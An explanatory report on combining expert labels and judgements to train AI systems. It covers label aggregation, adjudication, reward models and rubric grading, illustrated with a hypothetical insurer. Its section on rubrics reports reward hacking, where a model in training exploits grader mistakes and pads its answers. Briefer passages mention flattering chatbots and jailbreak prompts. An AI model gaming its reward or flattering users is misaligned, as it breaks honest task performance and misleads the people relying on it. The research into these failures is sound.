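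Hard items are one source of shared mistakes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension of Dawid-Skene called GLAD, which gives each labeller an ability score and each item an easiness score:

**chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))**

An assessor with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a claim with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. As easiness approaches zero, every assessor's accuracy approaches 50%. Low easiness does not describe a claim that misleads everybody in the same direction.

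Weighting votes cannot correct a bias that nearly everybody shares. If assessors in all five offices refer claims with handwritten receipts, the method rates them highly because they agree with each other, and it gives a lower rating to the one assessor who telephones the plumber to check the receipt and then pays the claim.

### Bias that belongs to a group

When only some groups share a bias, the differences between groups are at least visible. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared the labels that different groups of crowdworkers gave to Wikipedia comments. Native speakers of English labelled 16.9% of comments toxic, while non-native speakers labelled 11.8% of the same comments toxic. The paper's model, GroupAnno, treats a labeller's error rates as the sum of an overall average, an effect for each group the person belongs to and a personal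 effect. This helps most with new labellers. When a new Bristol assessor has given only ten labels, the insurer may have many more from other Bristol assessors, which it can use to help estimate the new assessor's error rates.

Liu and colleagues tested GroupAnno on two datasets with 40 simulated labellers and four labels per item. Majority vote recovered 72% and 75% of the true answers. A method that modelled individual labellers but not groups recovered about 91% and 92%, and GroupAnno, which models both, recovered 92.5% and 92.6%. Nearly all of the improvement over voting therefore came from modelling individuals. On three sets of Wikipedia comments labelled by real crowdworkers, classifiers trained with GroupAnno were 0.4 to 0.9 points more accurate than those trained with the individual method.

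A gap between two groups also can't show which of them is right. Native speakers may recognise insults that others miss, or they may be quicker to take offence. At the insurer, the groups would be offices, and the model could compare them only if they labelled some of the same claims.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proposes adjusting the consensus labels afterwards, so that different groups of items receive positive labels at similar rates. For the insurer, this could mean referring older and younger customers equally often. That would offset prejudice among assessors but would introduce errors if the two groups' claims really differed.

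### When each claim has only one label

All these methods need several labels per item, and the insurer's ordinary files contain one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get round this by skipping the consensus label. They train a language model on every label and, in the same process, learn one number between 0 and 1 for each labeller's expertise. With *K* possible answers, they assume:

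**chance of the label = expertise × model's probability for that label + (1 − expertise) / *K***

The method assumes that a labeller either knows the answer or guesses. Suppose the model gives "refer" a probability of 5% and an assessor clicks "refer". In ordinary training, this unexpected label would change the model a lot. If the assessor's expertise is 0.9, the label has 47% of that effect, and if it is 0.2, only 2%. Assessors whose labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else end up with a low expertise value and little influence.

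The researchers used four collections of real labels. From each they kept only the labellers who agreed most and least with the trusted answers, such as the top 150 and the bottom 150. The table gives the test accuracy of a mid-sized model when it could learn from all the labels on each item:

| Task | All labels, no weighting | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
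| Toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

With only one label per item, where voting and Dawid-Skene are impossible, REALM reached 92.4% on personal attacks and ordinary training 84.7%.

The insurer's situation is probably most like the emotion task in the last row of the table. The raters in that task were trained and of similar quality, and no method helped, whereas the first three tasks mixed excellent crowdworkers with very poor ones. The insurer's assessors are also trained, so it should measure how much their quality differs before it pays for weighting.

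Ghiasvand and colleagues also ran 162 comparisons with simulated labellers, and REALM beat unweighted training in 152 of them, by 5 points on average. The largest gain, 50 points, is weak evidence about real experts, because two of the three labellers in that test were right only 10% of the time on questions with two possible answers. REALM's expertise scores are also unreliable on two-way questions like "pay or refer". In one such test, a labeller who was right 90% of the time scored only 0.28. The models had at most 780 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the method doesn't cover free text such as letters.

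### Eleven intensive-care consultants

REALM reduces the influence of people whose labels a model can't predict. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) left such people out of the vote entirely in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 intensive-care records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record contained six numbers: the doses of two drugs, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate.

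The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half of these came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The models disagreed a great deal:

| Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Glasgow cases | 0.383 |
| Bern records, average over pairs of models | 0.255 |
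| Bern patients who left alive, all models together | 0.174 |
| Bern patients who died, all models together | 0.267 |

Agreement between pairs of models ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.48. Other kinds of model gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm doesn't explain the disagreement. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that doctors agree more about which patients will die than about which can leave, but they caution that the consultants used grade E too rarely for much analysis.

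The researchers then measured each consultant's "learnability", meaning how well the consultant's own model could reproduce that consultant's grades on cases held back from training. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 on the Bern records, while one trained on the majority vote of only those with learnability above 0.7 scored 0.438. They conclude that organisations should check learnability before seeking a consensus, and that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement should settle disagreements.

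The scoring method makes the improvement less impressive. F1, as calculated here, equals the share of correct answers. The correct answer was A for patients who left alive and E for those who died, so B, C and D always counted as wrong. Choosing between A and E by coin toss would have scored 0.5, higher than both votes. The test therefore favoured models that used the extreme grades. Two of the three consultants whom the paper calls highly learnable had the models that correctly identified the most patients leaving alive, so the selected group may have scored higher because its models were more inclined to answer A.

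A second experiment supports this suspicion. The researchers used five hourly records for each of 1,064 patients and averaged each model's grades, giving more weight to the later hours. When only extreme averages counted as predictions of discharge or death, the learnable group again did much better. When averages in the middle of the scale counted too, it did only slightly better, and the correlation between a consultant's learnability and their model's success in Bern was −0.51, meaning that more learnable consultants tended to have worse models. The correlation in the original test was +0.51. With only 11 consultants, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

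The claim about super experts has even weaker support. The data were anonymous, so nobody knew which consultants were senior. The researchers reasoned that if super experts existed, consultants whose grades were easier to learn would also have models that performed better elsewhere. But learnability measures how easily a program can imitate someone, and a junior doctor who grades rigidly may be easier to imitate than a senior one who makes subtle judgements.

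Labels may be learnable only because the assessor follows a simple rule. A model can perfectly predict the labels of an assessor who refers every claim with a handwritten receipt, but not those of one who telephones the plumber, because the call isn't in the data. The insurer could still calculate learnability, as long as it treats a low score as a reason to talk to the assessor rather than to discard the labels. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that their study needs repeating with more cases, more clinicians and more balanced grades. They also warn that discarding labels can lose real differences in judgement, since even the models of two highly learnable consultants agreed with a kappa of only 0.27.

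### Voting or talking it through

Voting and weighting treat labels as fixed, but experts can also explain their labels and change their minds. Adjudication means settling a disagreement by discussion or by a further expert's decision. The classic comparison of adjudication with voting is *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017; published in a medical journal in 2018), on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

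Each specialist alone had found between 74% and 82% of the cases that the final grades rated moderate or worse. Their majority vote had found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were found only in discussion. The specialists mostly erred by missing cases and rarely raised false alarms. Voting works badly for such errors because two people who overlooked a tiny lesion outvote the one who spotted it, while in a discussion that person can point it out to them.

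The same three people gave the final grades, so the comparison measures how much discussion changed their minds, not how often they were right. They did not discuss photographs on which all three already agreed, and any lesion that all three missed remained undetected.

A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist then looked for the cause of each difference between the panel's majority vote and the final grades. Of 193 differences, 36% were missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, and 16% were disputes over whether a spot was a bulge or a bleed. The retina specialists had also started with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began. A vote would have hidden this disagreement, but they agreed on sharper definitions as they talked.

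Discussion takes a lot of assessors' time. If two assessors label 10,000 claims and disagree on 10%, a third vote on each disputed claim takes 167 person-hours at ten minutes a claim, while a ten-minute discussion of each among three people takes 500. Krause and colleagues limited the time needed by using adjudicated grades only for the final test and for 3,737 photographs that guided their choice of model settings. The 1.6 million training photographs had ordinary grades.

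Adjudicated grades made progress easier to see. When the team fed the model sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the adjudicated grades, but by only about 0.01 measured against the majority vote. These models are long obsolete, but noisy reference labels can also hide improvements in modern models.

Later work tried to make adjudication cheaper. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) compared in-person meetings with an online tool in which specialists took turns reviewing a disputed image until they agreed. In one version of the tool, they also graded specific features of the eye. The insurer could use a similar tool across its five offices, and taking turns in writing might also make it harder for a senior assessor to dominate.

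*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of a national screening programme, saved specialists' time in another way. If the algorithm and the local grader agreed on an image that had not gone to adjudication, the study accepted their grade as correct. But when both made the same mistake, this method counted both as correct.

Asking one more expert to decide takes less time than a discussion, but that person's habits then strongly influence the final labels, as with the third pathologist who settled the disputes over dividing cells.

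### Keeping the disagreement

Engineers can also train the model on the share of experts who chose each label. If three of five assessors choose "refer" for a claim and two choose "pay", the target is 60% "refer" and 40% "pay", and the model learns to give "refer" a probability of 60%. With the majority label as the target, it would learn 100%, as if all five had agreed.

Voting before training makes a model overconfident because the majority labels understate how much the assessors disagree. Suppose each assessor has a 60% chance of referring any claim in a large set of similar claims. A model trained on the individual labels learns a probability of 60%. If the company instead trains the model on the majority vote of five assessors, it learns 68%, and with 25 assessors it learns 85%.

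Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against the single label in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that treating disagreement as noise silences minorities. Suppose a phrase offends one group and most labellers belong to another. The majority then labels the phrase harmless, and a test based on that label counts a model as correct when it agrees. Companies can make this worse by dropping people who dissent in order to raise agreement scores. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the demographic make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. They recommend keeping the distribution of labels, recording people's reasons and, for contested material, letting local experts deliberate.

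The argument is convincing for questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where the people the comment concerns may know best. It is less convincing for a missed microaneurysm, where the dissenting specialist was right about a fact and recording a one-third chance of disease would have preserved the other two specialists' mistake. The review is also a thematic reading of the literature and does not measure how much better distributions work. It left out journals, and its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which probably brought in many papers that already had the same outlook.

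A company can find out which kind of disagreement it has by showing the dissenters what the others saw. If Farid changes his label when Ella points to an altered date on the receipt, the claim had a correct label and his first one was wrong. If two assessors know all the facts and still disagree about whether a letter sounds cold, the company should keep both labels. In either case, it makes sense to store every label with the assessor's identity, so that engineers can calculate a vote without losing the individual labels.

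### Acting on one answer

The insurer can keep the probabilities in the model and choose an action for each claim afterwards. This answers the obvious objection to Munir and colleagues, which is that the insurer has to either pay a claim or refer it, and can't pay 40% of it because two of five assessors would pay. A screening clinic likewise has to send each patient either to a specialist or home.

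Krause and colleagues did this with their retinopathy model. It gave a probability for each grade, and the team set the cut-offs low so that the model would miss few serious cases. Of the 257 photographs on which the model and the specialists differed, the model's grade was at least two steps too high in 53 and at least two steps too low in only three. That suits a screening test, since a needless appointment does less harm than untreated disease.

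Suppose a referral costs the insurer £200 in investigators' time, and paying a claim that deserved referral loses £2,000 on average. Referring a claim is then worthwhile when the probability that it deserves referral is above 10% (£200 ÷ £2,000). A claim with a 20% probability should go to the investigators, even though a majority of labellers might well have voted to pay it.

That calculation requires the probability that the claim deserves referral, but the share of assessors who click "refer" shows only their opinion. Of the claims that one assessor in five would refer, investigators might find something wrong with 3% or with 40%. The insurer can estimate this percentage by having investigators check a random sample of such claims.

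## How do expert judgements of open-ended answers train a language model?

When claims assessors choose between two buttons, the insurer can count how many clicked each one. Letters are harder to combine, because two assessors writing to the customer with the flooded kitchen will produce different letters, and a vote can't merge them. Companies therefore usually have a model write the letters and ask experts to judge them. Experts can say which of two letters is better, or they can list what a good letter must contain, and a program can then check new letters against the list.

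### From comparisons to a reward model

Training on preference comparisons works like this:

1. The assistant drafts two letters, A and B, from the same claim file, and an assessor picks the better one.
2. A reward model, usually a language model that engineers have adapted to output a number, gives the letters scores, rA and rB.
3. The training program uses the Bradley-Terry formula below to turn the scores into the probability that an assessor prefers A. It then adjusts the reward model to make the assessor's actual choice more probable.
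4. After thousands of comparisons, the assistant writes new letters and the reward model scores them. Further training makes the assistant more likely to write letters that score well. No assessor has to read these letters.

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))**

Suppose the scores are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The formula gives a 62% probability that the assessor prefers A. The penalty, calculated as for the claims classifier, is 0.47 if the assessor picks A and 0.97 if they pick B.

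The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.0 and 100.5 would leave it unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether either letter is fit to send. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but that doesn't solve this problem.

### Two departments, two letters

The formula assumes that all raters share one set of tastes and differ only by chance. Suppose instead that 60% of the insurer's raters work in compliance and always prefer a cautious letter that lists every exclusion in the policy. The other 40% work in sales and always prefer a short one. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the cautious letter wins 60% of them, and the best-fitting gap between the scores is:

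**ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41**

The gap would also be 0.41 if every rater mildly preferred caution and picked the cautious letter six times out of ten. Nobody would then mind much which letter went out. In the insurer's case, 40% of the raters object to the cautious letter every time, but the reward model represents this disagreement as a mild preference shared by everyone. If training only raises the score, the assistant will end up writing the cautious letter every time.

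The winner also depends on how much each group rates. If each salesperson makes twice as many comparisons as each compliance officer, the short letter wins 80 out of every 140. The gap becomes −0.29 and the assistant learns to write short letters, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's department. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention these grants. Leaving them out is slightly better for most users but much worse for the few who need the money.

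A reward model trained on experts' comparisons of answers provably ranks the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Borda counts can behave oddly. Suppose the assistant also produces a clumsy version of the short letter, which everybody likes slightly less than the original:

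| | Against cautious | Against short | Against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious letter | – | wins 60% | wins 60% | 60% |
| Short letter | wins 40% | – | wins 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy short letter | wins 40% | wins 0% | – | 20% |

The short letter now ranks first because its wins over a worse copy of itself count in its favour. So the reward model's ranking can depend on which drafts the assistant happened to produce for the comparisons.

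Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, a compromise that both departments rank second could replace the clumsy letter. With honest answers, the cautious letter would average 60%, the compromise 50% and the short letter 40%. If the salespeople pretended to like the compromise best, its average would rise to 70% and it would beat the cautious letter, which they like less.

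Comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always recover each answer's average value to the raters. However, the usual method ranks answers by their average value if the hidden influences on raters act like random noise that is the same for every answer. Tiredness may act like this, but opposite tastes in different departments don't.

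The paper proposes giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. An answer that divides raters should get a wide range, and developers can choose answers by the low end of the range to avoid ones that some raters might strongly reject. The researchers tested this with 2023 models on a public set of chatbot comparisons. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's training data didn't show which criterion they had used. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Their best version did so for 13% when they used the low end of its range, but its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. When they used the middle of the range, it scored the harmful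 answer higher for 32% of the prompts, which was worse than the standard model.

A wide range shows that raters disagree about a letter, but not which raters hold which view. The insurer can preserve differences between departments by recording each rater's department and training a separate reward model for each one, much as it can keep the distribution of labels on a claim. Someone then has to decide which department's preferences apply to which letters. For example, refusals might call for a cautious letter and payment confirmations for a short one.

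### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts in the same profession can also judge by different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, had written the answers. After discussing the scales and practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

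The table shows two measures of their agreement, the intraclass correlation for a single rater and Krippendorff's alpha:

| Criterion | Intraclass correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.00 |
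| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 |

All eight correlations are below 0.40, a common threshold for poor reliability. In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, so a safe but cold answer failed. Expert C cared most about cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional.

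Few answers did that, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8. A large, steady difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, but the intraclass correlation is slightly positive, so on average the scores rose and fell together a little.

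Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall intraclass correlation from 0.27 to 0.53, and the correlation for boundaries from 0.09 to 0.22. The averages are more reliable but harder to interpret. If Expert A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the midpoint of 3 matches neither expert's score. Jafari and colleagues argue that a model trained on such averages would learn a compromise that nobody chose. They recommend that raters state their outlook before they start, and that developers keep the ratings from each outlook separate.

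The study didn't involve training a model, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown. Its conclusions about reward models also need qualifying, because preference comparisons cancel out differences in how strict experts are overall. Expert C might score two answers 2 and 3 where Expert A scores them 4 and 5, but both would prefer the second answer. Comparisons wouldn't remove disagreements about which answer is better, and the study doesn't show how much of the problem those disagreements caused.

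The abstract says that answers about suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but the paper's table shows slightly more disagreement over answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent the whole profession. Still, their disagreement shows that experts with similar training can judge by different standards even when they use the same scale.

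The psychiatrists might disagree less about boundaries if the criterion were split into two questions, whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. They could probably agree on both. They would still have to decide whether an answer that only suggests professional help is good enough.

### From a rubric to a score

Rubrics split judgements in this way. An expert reads a customer's request and lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, with points for each item. A second language model, the grader, then reads any number of answers and decides which items each one meets. Unlike an AI that labels claims in place of assessors, the grader applies standards that experts have written. Take a letter refusing a claim:

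| Criterion | Points | True of this letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the reason for the refusal | +8 | Yes |
| Explains how to appeal | +6 | Yes |
| States the deadline for an appeal | +4 | No |
| Blames the customer | −6 | No |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn such a list into a reward between 0 and 1. Ignoring minus signs, the program adds up the points for each desired item the letter contains and each undesired item it avoids, then divides by the total points for all items. This letter gets (8 + 6 + 6) / 24 = 0.83. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write letters with high rewards, as it does with a reward model's scores.

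HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, instead divides the points earned by the highest possible total, which gives this letter 14 / 18 = 0.78. A blank page would score 0 under this rule, but 0.25 under the other one because it doesn't blame the customer.

### Do experts agree when they have a rubric?

HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries, with 26 types of medical training, contributed to it over a year. They wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader.

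To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, from 186 of the physicians. It cites OpenAI's finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the grader and a physician. By the paper's own count, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of all the judgements were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little below 0.4.

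Differences in physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, much less than among the psychiatrists. This may be partly because the physicians chose "met" or "not met" instead of a grade from 1 to 5. They disagreed in 28% of cases when information was missing or a question was ambiguous, but in only 13% when the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as when nothing was uncertain. So when raters disagree about a letter, the insurer should check whether they could see the whole claim file. This won't settle most disputes, since missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The judgements cover just 34 widely used criteria, so they provide little evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

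*GDPval*, another OpenAI test, uses comparisons instead (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, built its 1,320 tasks from their real work. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked work by people and by models without being told which was which, though some could probably guess because Grok occasionally named itself in its answers. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

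The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, there were no ties, and mistakes were independent, an expert would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%, a gap of seven points rather than five. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

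Later tests extend rubrics to other professions. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 19,356 criteria for questions in law and finance. *MKA* (2026) had three experts grade the work of AI agents on professional tasks.

| | What experts judged | Experts with each other | Automated grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 55–75% | 55–75% |
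| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 71% | 66% |
| PRBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | kappa 0.59 | kappa 0.61 (GPT-4.1) |
| *MKA* | Whether a piece of work meets a criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The percentages and kappas aren't directly comparable, and chance agreement varies between the tests. But *MKA* suggests that with precise enough criteria, experts can agree almost perfectly on whether a piece of work meets them.

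### Choosing and weighting the criteria

When criteria are self-contained and objective, the rater's taste hardly matters. Anyone can check, for example, whether a letter states the appeal deadline. But somebody still has to decide that the deadline belongs on the list of criteria and how many points it is worth, so Akyürek and colleagues are partly right when they say that such criteria provide "objectivity and style-neutrality".

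Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria in PRBench, but they were reviewing criteria that someone else had already written, which is an easy test to pass. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), for example, graders first scored answers on their own, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with the automated ones, close to the level of agreement among the graders. Yet they judged all the automatically written rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable. A harder test would be to have two experts separately write rubrics for the same question, then count how many criteria appear in both.

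Changing the weights in a rubric can change which answer scores highest, even if the criteria stay the same. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that with equal weights, several minor criteria can outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria reward the same feature more than once. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for stating the right decision, using the customer's name, sounding polite and keeping paragraphs short. A letter that states the wrong decision but meets the other three criteria scores three points, while a letter that meets only the first scores one.

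Using a rubric can move experts' disagreement from the comparisons to the weights. For example, the insurer's compliance and sales departments might use a rubric with two criteria, "lists every exclusion that applies" and "has fewer than 150 words". They agree on which letters meet each criterion, but compliance gives 8 of ten points to the exclusions and 2 to brevity, while sales does the reverse. If the insurer averages the weights across its raters, the cautious letter scores 0.56 and the short letter 0.44.

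The clash is easier to deal with in the rubric, because managers can see it and set the weights openly instead of letting the number of raters in each department decide. The rubric also shows that a letter under 150 words that lists every exclusion would get full marks from both sides, which comparing the two original letters could not reveal. The insurer can find out which criteria people weight differently with a measure from *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026), a study of how university supervisors weight grading criteria. The measure divides the standard deviation of a criterion's weights by their mean. It is 0.52 for the exclusions, and would be zero if everyone chose the same weight.

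### Meeting the criteria and missing the purpose

A model in training can raise its reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical rubrics with a weak grader, and used three stronger models to check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the previous check. All three stronger models rejected 39% of those marks early in training and 65% by the end. The most common mistake was to mark a criterion as met when it required two things, such as an apology and a deadline, and the answer had only one. With a better grader, the share of rejected marks stayed between 15% and 21%.

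A better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the better grader to the original model. Judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the same judges preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.9 lower for conciseness and 0.9 lower for factual correctness.

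The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, in which about 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something and only 9% depended on its being true or avoiding a fault. Listing what a letter should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. An insurer that rewards its assistant for mentioning the excess, the policy clause, the appeals process and the helpline may train it to write every customer a three-page letter, even when a short one would do.

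The judges in this experiment were language models, and another model had generated the training rubrics. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, with 76% of their weight on including things, but the trained model showed the same pattern when scored with them. Rising scores can hide such a decline, much as users' votes did before ChatGPT became too flattering.

Rubrics can also miss dangerous mistakes. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had a model insert one medical error into each of many otherwise unchanged answers, then scored both versions with the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical tests. The most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half, the HealthBench rubrics ranked the original above the damaged version 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was close to guessing for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor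 with about two criteria per question instead of eleven.

Clinicians reviewed a sample of these errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics detected least reliably, although clinicians strongly agreed that they mattered. The rubrics worked best when a criterion stated the exact fact that the error had changed. At the insurer, a letter that promises £5,000 instead of £500 meets the criterion "states the amount payable", but not "states that the company will pay £500".

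Nobody can write a criterion for every possible error, so Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that searches the web to check each claim in an answer. Where the rubric had given the same score to an original answer and a version with an inserted error, the program caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those flags were real mistakes.

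Changing the reward helps reduce padding. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward an answer for covering the rubric and also require each part of the answer to be necessary and true. On HealthBench, the model trained this way beat the original model in 74% of comparisons, compared with 22% for the model trained with the usual reward. Its answers were shorter and still covered about as much of the rubric.

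The insurer can check for the same decline by asking assessors to compare letters from the old and new versions of its assistant without seeing the rubric. If the new letters score higher on the rubric but assessors prefer the old ones, the assessors should explain why. For example, the new letters may be too long or quote a clause from someone else's policy. The insurer can add a criterion for either fault before it trains the next version.

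## What supervision keeps many labellers reliable?

Large groups of labellers need routine checks. A good rubric or method of combining votes achieves little if 200 assessors understand the same instruction differently, or apply it differently in January and June. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend labelling in batches and checking the quality of each one. If it isn't good enough, the team corrects the labels, retrains the labellers or rewrites the guideline before starting the next batch. Once the results are steady, the batches can grow and the checks can become lighter.

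The insurer could divide the work like this:

| Step | Owner |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision that the label serves | Head of claims |
| 2. Draft the guideline | A senior assessor and an engineer |
| 3. Pilot it, discuss disagreements and revise | The same two people, with assessors from all five offices |
| 4. Qualify the assessors | Training manager |
| 5. Assign claims, including shared, gold and repeated ones | Labelling manager |
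| 6. Settle disputes | A panel of assessors from several offices |
| 7. Audit finished labels | Investigators who don't report to the model team |
| 8. Watch for drift | An analyst outside the model team |
| 9. Record who labelled what, and under which guideline | Engineers |

The engineers who build the model shouldn't be the only ones who judge the labels. They know less about claims than assessors do, and they want a high test score, which they can get by dropping the claims that assessors dispute. The journal version, *Dataset Annotation Quality Management*, reports that 29 of about 300 papers on text datasets mentioned filtering out items because labellers disagreed. The remaining items are probably easier, so a model tested on them looks better than it is.

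People who create a dataset can also misjudge its quality without any such temptation. The creators of TACRED, a collection of sentences labelled with the relationship between two things mentioned in each, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% had wrong labels. Other researchers later inspected the whole collection and put the figure at 23.9%. Chance can't explain the gap, because it accounts for an error of only about three percentage points either way in a sample of 300. The creators probably applied a different standard or overlooked the same mistakes as their labellers. If so, they needed a different inspector, since inspecting 3,000 items themselves would have given them much the same answer. Klie and colleagues instead use this case to argue for larger samples.

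### Writing a guideline for people who know the job

The head of claims first has to decide what "refer" means, since assessors may use it both for suspected fraud and for claims above their payment limit. A more precise question would be "On the evidence in this file, is it worth spending £200 on an investigation?" Claims above an assessor's limit can then have a separate button.

For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021), Freeman, Hammel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on medical-imaging AI at Google Health, where the researchers also worked. The teams covered eyes, skin, radiology and pathology. A doctor and an engineer typically wrote the labelling guidelines together, and these ranged from two to 87 pages.

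Much of that length came from the difference between treating patients and labelling pictures. A doctor assessing the risk of glaucoma, an eye disease, would normally consider the patient's age, family history and eye pressure. The labellers had only a photograph of the retina, so the guideline had to define exactly what to look for in it. One expert had described diagnosing glaucoma as "I know it when I see it", which doesn't tell a colleague how to do it. The team therefore had labellers answer questions about 11 features of the optic nerve before rating the overall risk. An assessor could likewise record the age of the policy, the type of receipt and the date of the photographs before deciding whether to refer a claim.

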